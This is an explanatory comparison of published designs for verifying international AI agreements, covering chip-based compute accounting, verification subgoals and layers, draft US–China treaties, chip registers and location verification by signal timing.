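# Published designs for verifying international AI agreements, 2023–2026: a comparison

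## What a verification design has to establish

An international AI agreement is a deal between states that limits which AI systems they, or the companies on their territory, may build or run. Verification means checking whether the parties keep the agreement. Since 2023, think tanks, university groups and governance institutes have published verification designs, most of them centered on the specialized processors that large AI systems need. The designs share two terms from computer security. The *prover* is the party that must show it is keeping the agreement, usually a state together with its companies, and the *verifier* is the party that checks. In an agreement between two rival states, each state is both prover and verifier.

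### Why states want proof first

*Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025), a report led from Oxford, compares the choice between restraint and racing to a prisoner's dilemma. Both states would rather hold back together than race, but each does worst if it holds back alone. Restraint can last if the two expect to go on dealing with each other and each can tell when the other has cheated, since the threat of retaliation can't deter cheating that goes undetected. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a RAND working paper, gives an example in which careless AI development would help terrorists get weapons of mass destruction. A state that is careful on its own still faces those terrorists, because other states' systems can help them, and it has weakened its own AI industry for nothing.

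States have sometimes, but not always, insisted on verification before accepting an arms control treaty. They held off from the Chemical Weapons Convention for decades, until they had solved the verification problem. But they accepted the Biological Weapons Convention without a verification protocol, partly because the great powers doubted that a secret violation would seriously threaten them. So states demand stronger proof when a hidden violation could do more damage. Harack and colleagues expect them to demand strong proof for AI because of its possible strategic value. That is a guess about how governments will come to see the technology, and weaker evidence might be enough for a modest agreement.

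### Why the designs start from chips

A developer *trains* a model by running large amounts of data through it and adjusting its internal numbers, called *weights*, until its output is good enough. Using the finished model, for instance to answer a question, is called *inference*. Both require data, algorithms (the code and methods) and compute (the chips that do the arithmetic).

Chips are the easiest of these to police. Sastry and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, give four reasons:

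- Large clusters are hard to miss. One with 20,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips draws more than 25 megawatts, before counting cooling and networking.
- Whoever holds a chip can keep others from using it, and while it does one job it cannot do another.
- Anyone can count chips and look up their speed.
- Very few firms can make them. When Sastry and colleagues wrote, Nvidia had over 90% of the market for designing data center GPUs, the Taiwanese firm TSMC made most of the world's most advanced AI chips, and a single company, ASML in the Netherlands, built the lithography machines that TSMC relied on.

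Data and algorithms have almost none of these properties. Once someone publishes a method, anyone can copy it for free. The US government tried to restrict the RSA encryption algorithm in the 1970s and failed. Electricity leaves a large physical trace, but Baker and colleagues note that it has so many other uses that a verifier trying to account for all of it would be prying into the whole economy.

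Verification based on chips has limits. Sastry and colleagues concede that a state might hide a data center underground or inside another industrial site, and that finding a data center does not show what it is computing. Chip use is also an imperfect measure of danger. Scher and Thiergart (2025), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, would prefer rules that ban dangerous AI outright, but think people understand the dangers too poorly to write them. They settle for a proxy, checking that chips are not doing large training runs.

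### Measuring the work

A FLOP is one arithmetic operation on numbers with a fractional part (a "floating-point operation"). FLOP measures an amount of work, such as the size of a training run, and FLOP/s measures the speed of a chip. Epoch AI's *Estimation*, the documentation for a database of AI models, connects them with a simple product:

training FLOP = number of chips × seconds × peak FLOP/s × utilization

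Utilization is the fraction of a chip's peak speed that it achieves in use. It is well below 100% because chips spend time waiting for memory and for each other.

NVIDIA lists the H100's speed as 1,979 trillion operations per second in 16-bit arithmetic, a common number format for training. That figure includes the gain from "sparsity", a shortcut in which the chip skips zeros. According to a specification sheet from the University of Tübingen, the speed halves without it, so the ordinary peak is about 989 trillion, or close to 10^15 FLOP/s. At 40% utilization, an H100 delivers about 4×10^14 FLOP/s, the rate used in the rest of the comparison.

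The 40% is a convention, and real runs vary widely. Epoch AI puts large distributed runs at 30–50%. *Deep Ignorance* (2025), a study of filtering training data, measured 56% on a small cluster of 128 H100s. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives 21% for the main training phase on Nvidia's newer B300. The B300's peak speed is more than twice the H100's, so 21% is still about 470 trillion useful operations per second. Meta reported 390 trillion operations per second per chip across 32,000 GPUs while training its Llama 4 Behemoth model, which is very close to the working rate, though Meta used 8-bit arithmetic.

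At this rate, 10,000 H100s running for 90 days do about 3×10^25 FLOP. The largest training run in a summary by Epoch AI, for xAI's Grok 4, used about 5×10^26 FLOP, which would take 100,000 H100s nearly five months. The H100 is going out of use, and made up less than 10% of Nvidia's AI revenue according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026). But it is still the basis of a unit, the *H100-equivalent*, for comparing facilities with different chips.

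### The four things to check

Baker and colleagues offer the clearest account of what a verifier would have to know. They started from the practice of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose inspectors check that a state's nuclear declarations are correct and that they are complete. In the AI version, owners and users of large clusters confidentially report which chips they have and what they ran on them. Chips and uses that appear in those reports are *declared compute*, and everything else is *undeclared compute*. The verifier then has four subgoals:

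- **1.A** The prover really did the work it declared. This model came from this code and this data, or these answers came from this model.
- **1.B** The declared work has the properties the rule demands. The model passed its safety test, say, or the training data contained nothing forbidden.
- **2.A** The declared data centers did no other large job on the side.
- **2.B** The prover has no undeclared cluster, and no scattered stock of chips, big enough for a violation.

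If all four hold, it follows that the prover committed no large-scale violation. In practice each holds only with some probability, so the conclusion does too. "Large-scale" is a deliberately loose term for what thousands of high-end AI chips can compute over several months. The threshold isn't lower mainly because verification would then start to reach into people's homes. Baker and colleagues estimate that 100 high-end gaming cards match about 33 H100s, so verifying a rule on tens of AI chips would require checking that nobody is quietly collecting gaming cards.

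A hypothetical example shows how the four depend on each other. An agreement forbids training large models on virus genomes. A state declares one cluster of 10,000 H100s and one 90-day training run for a translation model, but it actually wants to train a forbidden model and has four ways to do so.

A party to the agreement can train a forbidden model on genomes using its declared chips, then submit a fabricated record of training a translation model. The record accounts for all the chips' time, the fake data contains no genomes, and there is no hidden facility to find. Only a check that the declared training took place would expose the deception.

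Or it can disguise the genomes inside the translation data and declare the run truthfully. The record is then accurate, so the verifier can catch the violation only if its tests detect the forbidden material.

A third way is to train both models on the same chips. The cluster can do about 3×10^25 FLOP in 90 days. Suppose the translation model needs half of that, and the state uses the other half to train the forbidden model. The state declares the translation model honestly and explains the missing compute by saying its engineers only managed 20% utilization. That excuse is not absurd, since at least one developer has reported 21%.

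Finally, it can put a second cluster in an undeclared building. Everything in its declaration is then true, so the verifier could re-run the translation training, test the model and account for every second on every declared chip without finding anything wrong.

Baker and colleagues treat a verification regime as only about as strong as its weakest subgoal, because a state that wants to cheat will take the route where it is least likely to get caught. If the odds of detection are 95% on three routes and 20% on the fourth, raising the other three to 99% gains the verifier almost nothing. The rule is approximate because the least-watched route may also be the most expensive, and because a state could spread a violation over several routes so that no single piece looks large. It might use a little unexplained time in a known data center and a few hidden chips elsewhere. To catch violations spread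 out in this way, Baker and colleagues suggest a margin, such as setting the threshold for each subgoal at half the threshold for the whole.

The hidden building differs from the other three problems because the verifier has no object to examine. According to Harack and colleagues, a state can easily show that it has something but struggles to show that it doesn't. Chips are finite, though, so the more of a state's known chips the verifier finds doing declared work, the fewer remain for anything else. That argument depends on an accurate estimate of the total, and secret chip production would undermine it.

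### Proving compliance without giving away secrets

A verifier who could read everything on every chip would have little trouble with the first three subgoals, but no major power would allow that much access. Monitoring has to reveal enough to prove compliance, but not so much that it endangers the inspected state. The political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, whom *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) quotes, call this the *transparency–security tradeoff* and consider it the main obstacle to arms control of any kind.

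According to *Cryptographic Data Exchange for Nuclear Warheads* (2025), US–Russian treaties have concentrated on missiles and other delivery systems, which are relatively easy to observe, because checking the warheads themselves would have exposed secrets. Counting AI chips is similar to counting missiles, but most proposed AI rules concern what the chips compute. Checking that is more like inspecting a warhead, because it could expose secrets.

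Inspections have also run into trouble over matters outside the agreement. Harack and colleagues note that Saddam Hussein kept obstructing UN inspectors in Iraq partly because he feared they would learn how his security apparatus worked and that foreign powers would use the knowledge against him. The IAEA's record is more encouraging, though the evidence comes from the agency itself. States have long worried that its inspectors might conduct industrial espionage, but in a report cited in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023), the IAEA says it knows of no substantiated leak of safeguards information since 1970. AI is a harder case in one respect, because someone who copies a model's weights has the model, while a nuclear inspector who learns how much uranium a plant holds does not obtain any of it.

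A prover would want to protect more than its weights. Training data may contain medical records or trade secrets, and the code contains methods that competitors would pay for. If a military or an intelligence service uses the same kinds of chips, its workloads may be state secrets.

There is less agreement about how sensitive the chips' locations are. Baker and colleagues think declarations of ownership are much less sensitive than declarations of use, and point out that the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear weapon bases were. Harack and colleagues argue that armed forces that come to see chips as crucial to their strength will not want a rival to know where all of them are. Both could be right about different chips, since a commercial data center is hard to hide and a military one may be worth hiding.

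The verifier also has information to keep secret. In *AI Verification*, Harack (2026) gives the example of a test for whether a model understands biological weapons, which may have to contain some of that knowledge. A prover who sees the questions in advance can also train a model to pass the test without meeting the rule's purpose.

The designs commonly use a computer instead of a person to inspect the prover's data. The data and the verifier's tests go into a machine that both sides trust, which outputs very little, ideally just "compliant" or "not compliant". Harack argues that a human inspector remembers whatever they see, whereas both sides can read a program line by line beforehand and confirm that it passes on nothing but the result. But if either side can tamper with the machine, the result is worthless or the secrets are exposed, and Harack would not rely on today's commercial versions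 to withstand a determined great power.

### What "end-to-end" means

A verification design is end-to-end if it provides evidence on every subgoal that the rule depends on. A single technique rarely does this. Satellite photographs may reveal an undeclared data center but not what its chips are computing. Re-running part of a declared training job can confirm that the job was genuine, but it doesn't show what else the same chips did that month. A chip inventory shows who owns the chips but not how they are used. Broad human sources such as whistleblowers are an exception, since they might in principle report any kind of violation, if they know about it and dare to speak.

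Baker and colleagues use the term *layer* for a set of similar mechanisms that covers all four subgoals by itself. Two layers that rest on different assumptions give the verifier two separate chances to notice the same violation. Two techniques that address only declared training do not help the verifier detect a hidden facility.

What counts as end-to-end verification also depends on the rule, and narrower rules require less checking. If an agreement only requires a company to serve its customers the model it advertises, the verifier can stop at 1.A, because nothing the company does elsewhere would break the agreement. If an agreement caps how much computing power a state may own, 2.B is enough, because it doesn't matter how the chips are used. A ban on some kind of training requires the verifier to check the declared training, the known data centers and the possibility of hidden ones. The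 verifier can skip the details of ordinary inference if there is another way to confirm that it is not training in disguise. Any rule that limits how much compute a state may have, or what it may do with large amounts of it, requires a search for undeclared chips.

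## The designs and the agreements they are meant to check

The checks an agreement needs depend on its rule, so it matters which rule each design was meant to check. Some designs were meant to police large training runs. Others were built as tools for whatever states might agree on, and two groups each drafted a complete agreement between the United States and China.

### Checks on large training runs

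In the Harvard paper *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, Shavit (2023) proposed a way to check rules on training runs that need large numbers of data center chips. Such rules might cap a run's FLOP, forbid some kinds of training data, limit how much of the training uses reinforcement learning (learning from rewards), or set a maximum score on a test of dangerous skills. Software on each chip would occasionally save a copy of the weights in its memory. Inspectors would pick a random sample of chips, and the owner would have to produce the record of a training run that explains the saved copies. Chipmaking countries would track every chip to prevent secret stockpiles. Shavit left out consumer hardware, small training runs and the use of finished models, and presented the design as a set of open problems for others to solve.

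Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024), in *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, describe ten methods for detecting unauthorized training runs and unauthorized data centers, and sort them by how much help the verifier needs. Five need nothing from the suspected state: satellite and infrared images, whistleblowers, energy monitoring, customs data and financial intelligence. Three need its permission, because inspectors have to enter data centers, chip factories or the offices of AI developers. The last two, chips that report their location and chips that report forbidden use, need the chipmakers' cooperation. For most of the first five, they give a precedent from another field, and for all five they describe ways to evade detection. A state could pump a data center's heat into a large body of water, for example, or put the data center inside a power plant. The paper is more a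 catalog of methods than a system, and they call it a first step.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, by Scher and Thiergart, sets three goals for a verifier: find out where AI chips are, confirm that known chips are not doing a large training run, and confirm that a safety test used the right model and an honest procedure. Both work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group known for its warnings about superintelligence (AI smarter than people at every mental task). They assume that the cheater is a well-funded state. Most of their mechanisms need years of research, but for many of the technical ones they also name a cruder substitute, such as having inspectors count chips and put up cameras. They think physical access can often replace the missing technology if governments want an agreement badly enough.

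### Tools for whatever rule states choose

*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) describes the "FlexHEG", a tamper-proof case that holds an AI chip and a second processor, which can read everything that goes in and out of the chip. ARIA, a British government agency that funds high-risk research, commissioned the three-part series. The device could prove that a training run stayed under a set number of FLOP without revealing how many it used. It could also prove roughly where a chip is, how a model scored on a test, or that a model runs only on approved machines. States could also have it block forbidden work, under rules that the chip's owner or a group of governments could update. The device can check and restrict only the chips inside such a case.

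Baker and colleagues' RAND paper, the source of the four subgoals, is the most systematic of the designs. It covers rules on models, data and code wherever someone uses thousands of AI chips for months. The exact rule matters little to them, since in nearly every case the verifier has to establish which model, data and code the prover used and then run tests on them. They propose six layers:

- **Security features in the chips.** The chip itself keeps traces of what it did. This could leave the smallest margin of error, but the verifier has to trust whoever made the chip.
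- **Network taps.** Devices copy the data passing between chips, and the verifier checks the copies against the declared work. Engineers could add them to existing data centers, though the strongest versions need redesigned hardware next to the chip.
- **Analog sensors.** Power meters and similar instruments show how much work the chips did in total, and the verifier re-runs parts of the declared work to see whether it is genuine.
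- **Whistleblower programs.** Staff get a safe and rewarding way to report violations.
- **Interviews.** The verifier questions staff and looks for inconsistencies.
- **National intelligence.** Spy agencies use human sources, hacking and intercepted signals.

Once all six of Baker and colleagues' layers are in place, a cheater would have to evade every one. Three independent layers that each had an even chance of catching a violation would together catch it seven times in eight. But the layers are only "largely" independent. The taps and the sensors both need small computer clusters that the two sides trust to analyze the data, so a flaw in those clusters could compromise both. Whistleblower programs and interviews both fail if the state keeps the secret among a few loyal people. The scheme uses satellite images only as a supplement.

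Harack and colleagues start from the agreements rather than the verification mechanisms. They sort possible agreements into five families and assess one or two examples from each, first as if states began today and then as if they had already put in five years of serious effort.

States could already verify an agreement to pool resources, because a joint institution normally shows its members how it uses their contributions. They could also verify transfers of knowledge or chips, provided that the giver can tolerate the risk of later misuse. Five more years would not change that assessment, because the risk is political. Over the same period, the assessment for a scheme to detect and respond to emergencies in AI computing would change from "no" to "maybe". For rules on what data centers compute, it would change from "no" to "yes", which is the largest change and concerns the family of agreements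 that all the other designs address. For rules on AI-enabled weapons, it would improve only from "very limited" to "limited".

Harack and colleagues deliberately assumed difficult conditions, which strengthens their "yes" for data centers. They assumed that a state can spread one training run over many small sites with little loss, that algorithms improve fast, that armies and intelligence services use AI for secret work, and that a treaty may have to cover even that work. They see two routes, one using security features that some AI chips already have and the other using new network equipment. In both, the prover hands over cryptographic fingerprints of its data, and a neutral data center later tests the data itself. Their verdict is weaker on undeclared sites, where they fall back on satellites and spies to discourage false declarations.

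*A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* (Cankaya, 2026), a working draft from MIRI, is the most recent of these designs. It lists some rules that the United States and China might want. Developers would have to keep a model's written reasoning readable, report every model during and after training, deploy only approved models, and prevent approved models from being put to banned uses such as covert influence campaigns. The last rule is the hardest to check because an approved model doing a banned job runs on the same chips, has the same weights and can use the same number of FLOP as one doing a permitted job.

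Cankaya therefore wants evidence on every forward pass, which is one run of data through the model. Network taps record the traffic. The prover keeps the record, and the verifier gets only fingerprints of it. The verifier then picks random samples, and isolated computers check them. The system should fit into existing data centers and cost less than 10% of the hardware it monitors, ideally less than 1%. Cankaya treats the evidence requirement as open to debate and asks readers whether it is too ambitious.

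### Two complete deals

MIRI also published a draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). It proposes that the United States and China lead a worldwide halt, which might last decades. Training above 10^24 FLOP would be illegal, and training between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would need approval and monitoring. Intelligence and police agencies would track down existing chips. Nobody could keep more than 16 H100-equivalents (worth about $500,000 in 2025) together outside a monitored facility.

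The treaty also restricts research into better algorithms. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed for a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. After six years at that rate, a training run just under the 10^24 FLOP limit could reach a level of ability that takes about 7×10^26 FLOP today, more than Grok 4 used. Monitoring chips can't detect someone working out a better algorithm on a whiteboard, so this part of the treaty relies on interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence. Scher and colleagues consider this workable because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to do such research. Inspectors would also check that permitted training runs use only approved methods, since an unfamiliar algorithm would be a sign of illegal research.

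AI 2040's *Plan A*, which the AI Futures Project published in July 2026, is a policy recommendation in the form of a story. In the story, the United States and China make a deal in 2029, all AI research becomes public, dozens of companies catch up with the leaders, and superintelligence arrives only in 2040. AI progress continues slowly and in the open, and verification is mainly meant to stop anyone from racing ahead in secret.

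*Introducing Plan A*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, reports an estimate that the two governments could trace 98.5% of existing chips, partly through the chipmakers' customer records. The chips would then move to licensed data centers that the other side's auditors may inspect. Each country would regulate its own companies and let the others check, with no world regulator, according to *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, a summary of an interview about the plan. The summary puts the cost of the equipment the plan needs at perhaps 0.1–1% of the cost of each new data center. Some of that equipment doesn't exist yet. A list of further work for *Plan A* includes a way to convert data centers so that they can run finished models but not train new ones.

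### What each design checks

The table compares the designs on five things a verifier might want to know. "Full" means that the design includes a direct check of the item on the chips it covers. "Partial" means that the check covers only some uses, relies on indirect signs or serves as a backup. The marks describe coverage, so a design may be marked "full" for a check that nobody has built yet.

| Design | Compute totals | Chip location | Workloads | Model identity | Hidden capacity |
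|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shavit | Full | Partial (tracks owners) | Partial (training only) | Partial (training only) | Partial (new chips only) |
| Wasil and colleagues | Partial (estimates from power use) | Full | Partial (audits and chip alerts) | None | Full |
| Scher and Thiergart | Full | Full | Full | Full | Partial (mainly by tracking chips) |
| Petrie and colleagues (FlexHEG) | Full | Full | Full | Full | None |
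| Baker and colleagues | Full | Full | Full | Full | Full |
| Harack and colleagues | Full | Full | Full | Full | Partial (backs up declarations) |
| Scher and colleagues (MIRI treaty) | Full | Full | Full | Partial (existing or new model) | Full |
| Cankaya | Full | None | Full | Full | None |
| AI 2040 (Plan A) | Partial (counts chips) | Full | Full | Full | Full |

FlexHEGs and Cankaya's system provide a lot of information about the chips they monitor but none about other chips, so neither could verify a ban on large training runs by itself. Wasil and colleagues' methods might detect an unknown data center, but several of them would reveal little about what it computes. Baker and colleagues' row is full partly because they set out to cover every subgoal, and it depends on more unbuilt technology than Wasil and colleagues' row does.

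The MIRI treaty is rated "partial" for model identity because its rule requires inspectors to know whether a chip is training a new model or running an old one, but mostly not which old model it is running. Under Cankaya's rules, not knowing which model is running would be a serious gap.

Scher and Thiergart's coverage of hidden capacity is "partial" by choice. They discuss ways to find secret data centers but think tracking the chips is more reliable. All the chips come out of a few factories, while developers are getting better at joining many small, hard-to-spot sites into one training run. They would still have governments both track chips and look for secret data centers.

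### How much compute is too much

Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, a paper from the nonprofit Existential Risk Observatory, looked for numerical limits in eight proposals and found them in four. One is the MIRI treaty. Another is *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, in which Al Ramiah and colleagues (2025) designed a "Compute Pause Button" that would block training runs above an agreed size through technical limits on chips, supply-chain tracking and legal authority over both. The other two are *A Narrow Path* by Miotti and colleagues and Anthony Aguirre's essay *Keep the Future Human*, both from 2025.

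The table gives the limits and the time 10,000 H100s would need to reach each ban's threshold at the working rate of 4×10^14 FLOP/s per chip.

| Proposal | Training banned above | Approval or license needed above | 10,000 H100s reach the ban in | Limit on chips or speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues (MIRI treaty) | 10^24 FLOP | 10^22 FLOP | 3 days | More than 16 H100-equivalents only in monitored facilities |
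| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10^25 FLOP | None given | 29 days | None given |
| Miotti and colleagues | 10^27 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP | 8 years | License above 10^17 FLOP/s, ban above 10^19 |
| Aguirre | 10^27 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP | 8 years | License above 10^18 FLOP/s, ban above 10^20 |

The ban thresholds differ by up to a factor of a thousand. Grok 4's training run, at 5×10^26 FLOP, would have been legal with a license under the two loosest proposals but 500 times over the limit in the MIRI treaty. Scher and colleagues cite a threefold yearly gain from better algorithms, and at that rate a thousandfold gain takes a little over six years. Without limits on research, the MIRI treaty would then allow models as capable as those the loosest proposals allow today. Scher and colleagues defend the treaty's low threshold by pointing out that nobody can predict at what size a model becomes dangerous. They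 also want to stop before such a model exists, because afterwards governments would have to control its use as well as its training.

The treaty also limits post-training, which is further training of a finished model, to 10^23 FLOP. Its rule on chips doesn't quite match its rules on training. A cluster of sixteen H100s can legally go unmonitored. It would need about five years to reach the ban's threshold of 10^24 FLOP, so it is too slow to break the ban in practice, but it would pass 10^22 FLOP, where a developer must ask for approval, in 18 days. Below the ban, the approval rule therefore depends partly on developers volunteering to ask.

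Limits on computing speed serve a different purpose from limits on training. If Miotti and colleagues' cap of 10^19 FLOP/s applies to a single facility, that facility could run about 10,000 H100s at peak speed and would need eight years to break the training ban, which would give other governments a long time to notice. Aguirre's cap of 10^20 FLOP/s applies to inference, so it limits what a model can do after training.

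Aguirre also counts training compute in an unusual way, by including the compute used to prepare the data. If another AI model produced some of that data, the total includes that model's compute too, and so on back to the point where a person made a significant change. This closes a loophole that would let a developer do most of the computation in one model and pass the results to a second. It also makes verification harder, because a verifier would have to know the history of the training data as well as how many hours the chips ran. Two treaties that both specify "10^27 FLOP" could therefore need quite different checks.

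### Where eight proposals put their effort

Koopmanschap and Barten mainly wanted to see which parts of the problem the proposals cover. They chose eight that describe concrete measures in some detail: the four with limits, plus Wasil and colleagues, Harack and colleagues, Baker and colleagues, and Scher and Thiergart. They left out papers on institutions or on a single measure. They then grouped similar measures and marked which proposals include each.

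Their framework rests on one principle, that any capacity large enough to break the agreement must be under control. Three sub-problems follow:

- **Preventing escape.** Chips in monitored facilities must not break the rules.
- **Preventing uncontrolled acquisition.** New chips must go into monitored facilities.
- **Detecting hidden capacity.** Somebody has to find the existing chips that are not in monitored facilities.

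The sub-problem of preventing escape roughly combines Baker and colleagues' subgoals 1.A, 1.B and 2.A, and the other two sub-problems split 2.B into chips not yet made and chips that already exist. The split is useful because new and existing chips require different work. If every new chip goes straight from the factory into a monitored facility, the verifier has to search for hidden chips only once, when the agreement begins.

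Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that the proposals concentrate on monitoring known chips and cover acquisition and hidden capacity less. They list 15 kinds of measure against escape, 11 against uncontrolled acquisition and 8 for detection. The marks in their tables total 56 for escape, 34 for acquisition and 30 for detection.

But these totals depend on how finely each list is divided. Visual and infrared satellite images count as one measure, while licenses for developers and approval for training runs count as two. As a share of possible marks, the proposals score 47% on escape, 39% on acquisition and 47% on detection, and the gap between known and hidden chips disappears. A proposal also gets the same mark whether it devotes a sentence or a chapter to a measure.

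The tables are better evidence about particular proposals. The proposals by Al Ramiah and colleagues and by Aguirre include no measures for finding hidden capacity, while the other six all include satellites. Seven of the eight include a register of chip locations, and seven include on-site inspectors. Only the MIRI treaty would gather chips into monitored facilities as a measure in its own right. Three proposals include export controls on chips and two include caps on chip production, so most proposals leave out control over supply.

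Koopmanschap and Barten also note that most of the measures are slight variants of each other. This similarity is weaker evidence than eight independent opinions would be, because the field is small and several people worked on more than one of the designs. Aaron Scher co-wrote both MIRI proposals and Harack and colleagues' report. Miles Brundage contributed to that report and to Baker and colleagues' paper, and Peter Barnett contributed to the treaty and to Wasil and colleagues' paper.

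### Different rules and different methods

Several of the differences between the designs arise only because they serve different purposes. Baker and colleagues consider clusters of thousands of chips, while the MIRI treaty covers clusters as small as 16 because its ban starts at 10^24 FLOP, which 1,000 H100s could exceed in a month. Similarly, the compute totals that Cankaya objects to are nearly useless for catching a banned use of an approved model, but inspectors need them to check a cap on training compute.

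The rule also affects how much a few missing chips matter. According to the interview summary of Plan A, a secret project on smuggled chips couldn't keep pace with the public ones. That is plausible when the public projects are large and still advancing. Under the MIRI treaty they would have stopped, so a secret project would only have to pass the level they had reached. The treaty therefore needs a more thorough search for hidden chips than Plan A does, even if both use the same estimate of how many chips a search would find.

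Designs differ in other ways even when they check the same rule. Shavit accepted that governments might never find the chips already sold, and expected those chips to matter less as newer ones overtook them. Scher and colleagues disagree, arguing that old chips could become a small share of the total and still be numerous enough to train a dangerous model. Their argument seems stronger, and the growth in the number of chips since Shavit wrote supports it. Shavit wrote of hundreds of thousands of chips, while the Epoch AI count that Koopmanschap and Barten use is 20.2 million.

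Researchers also disagree about how far verification should rely on people. Baker and colleagues count whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence as three of their six layers, each of which could in principle verify an agreement. Harack and colleagues think evidence from personnel is too unreliable to verify an agreement on its own and would use it alongside the technical checks. Baker and colleagues also call the effectiveness of all three layers unclear, which narrows the disagreement, but the two groups would still give different advice to a government that had to act before the technical layers were ready.

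The designs differ most over where to put the monitoring hardware. Shavit relies on the chip's own software and security features, and Petrie and colleagues seal a new processor in with the chip. Harack and colleagues would use security features that chips already have, but doubt that rival states could agree on new ones, because nobody can fully inspect a finished advanced chip without destroying it. They expect separate devices to be quicker to build and easier for both sides to examine. Cankaya goes further and tries to avoid any digital chip that both sides must trust. The MIRI treaty would start with inspectors who have constant access to the chips, and add on-chip monitoring later so that the inspectors can intrude less.

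The designs also differ on whether the equipment that detects a violation should be able to stop it. Petrie and colleagues see this as an advantage, since a chip that blocks forbidden work can restrain terrorists who don't fear punishment. Plan A includes switches that would let one country disable the other's newer chips if the deal collapsed. Baker and colleagues are warier, because whoever controls such a switch has power over everyone who depends on the chips. They suggest requiring several parties to approve any use of it. Petrie and colleagues' design also allows for shared control, since a group of states could hold the power to change the rules.

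## Counting the chips and knowing where they are

Nearly every design needs a list of AI chips and their locations, because a verifier can't check the work of a chip it doesn't know about. The easiest place to start the list is the factory, because new AI chips come out of a few plants before they go to data centers around the world.

### The factories

An AI chip is several parts in one package. One plant makes the logic, which does the arithmetic. Another makes high-bandwidth memory, which sits beside the logic and supplies data fast enough to keep it from idling. A packaging plant joins the two, and other companies test the result and build it into servers.

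Very few companies can do each step of making these chips. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, TSMC dominates both packaging and the most advanced logic, which it prints with extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines that only ASML builds. The memory comes from three companies, SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron. A state that wanted 10,000 undeclared chips would therefore need undeclared memory and packaging for them too, and inspectors could compare the counts at each step.

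Shavit proposed counting chips on the production line, with cameras continuously filming the key machines, as in the oversight of nuclear fuel production. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* adds human inspectors, stock audits and interviews with employees. The MIRI treaty, by Scher and colleagues, goes furthest. It would track each chip from fabrication until it is installed in a declared facility, and would halt production at any plant where tracking isn't possible. It also allows a cap on yearly output, so that no state can stockpile chips and then withdraw.

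The treaty leaves the methods for monitoring factories to an annex, which may be hard to write. Under a 1987 missile treaty, inspectors could weigh and sometimes x-ray trucks leaving a plant, but the outside of a chip reveals less than the size of a missile does. Taiwan, where TSMC is based, would also find it hard to join a treaty led by the United States and China because of its status. Scher and colleagues point out that Taiwan already accepts IAEA inspections without being a party to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, and suggest a similar arrangement.

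### The register

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* describes a ledger that would record who holds each chip after it leaves the factory, with producers, sellers and resellers reporting every transfer. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* adds a rule that data center chips may only be in production plants, data centers, storage sites or destruction sites, or in transit between them for a limited time. If an inspector found a large stock of chips anywhere else, that would be a violation, whatever the chips were being used for.

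The MIRI treaty has the most detailed rules for tracking chips. States would list the type, quantity, location and serial numbers of their chips and how the chips are connected, and update the list every 90 days. They would announce each transfer 14 days ahead and wait for approval. A broken chip would stay on the list until officials certified its destruction, since an owner might otherwise have it removed from the list and then repair it.

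Most of the designs include a register of chip locations, but they differ in what they combine it with. By Koopmanschap and Barten's count, Scher and Thiergart, like Harack and colleagues, combine it with both factory inspections and production tracking. Wasil and colleagues add only factory inspections, while Baker and colleagues and Aguirre add only production tracking. Miotti and colleagues propose only the register, and Al Ramiah and colleagues propose only production tracking. Shavit, whom the count doesn't cover, would register the owners of chips instead of their locations.

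Even tamper-proof hardware would require a register. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), a companion to the FlexHEG report, acknowledges that the first sealed cases might not withstand an owner with unlimited access. Inspectors would have to check randomly chosen devices for damage, so they would need to know who holds each device.

Inspectors can also use random checks to test the register itself. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes a chain of custody that makes the last recorded holder responsible for a missing chip. It argues that auditors needn't check every chip, because anyone training a frontier model has to divert many of them. Some arithmetic supports this. Suppose a state registers a million chips and moves 20,000 of them to a secret site. If inspectors ask to see 150 chips at random,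 the chance that at least one is missing is about 95%. They would have to ask for about 3,000 to have the same chance of catching a diversion of 1,000 chips. Both figures assume that the state can't return a chip in time for the inspection or pass off a fake.

### Timing a signal

Satellite navigation is a poor way for a chip to report its own position. AI Frontiers' *Can "Location Verification" Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* explains that the signals often can't get through data center walls. They are also easy to fake. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, cites an attack that cost about $200.

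IAPS recommends timing a signal instead. The check uses *landmarks*, which are servers at known places that the verifier trusts:

1. A landmark sends the chip a signed challenge, such as a new random number.
2. The chip signs the number with a secret key stored inside it and sends it back.
3. The landmark confirms that the signature belongs to that chip and notes how long the reply took.
4. Since no signal travels faster than light, the time sets a limit on how far away the chip can be.

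maximum distance = (round-trip time ÷ 2) × signal speed

Light travels about 300,000 kilometers per second in a vacuum and about 200,000 in optical fiber. If a signal takes 10 milliseconds to go from a landmark to the chip and back, the chip is at most 1,500 km from the landmark, or 1,000 km if the signal went through fiber. That distance is the radius of a circle around the landmark, and with several landmarks, the chip must be where the circles overlap.

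IAPS tried the method on real network measurements, with a landmark in Osaka. A signal from Tokyo took 4.665 milliseconds one way, which puts the chip within 933 km of Osaka and makes a location in China implausible. A signal from Shanghai took 24.24 milliseconds. That allows any distance up to 4,848 km, so the verifier can't rule out China and should investigate.

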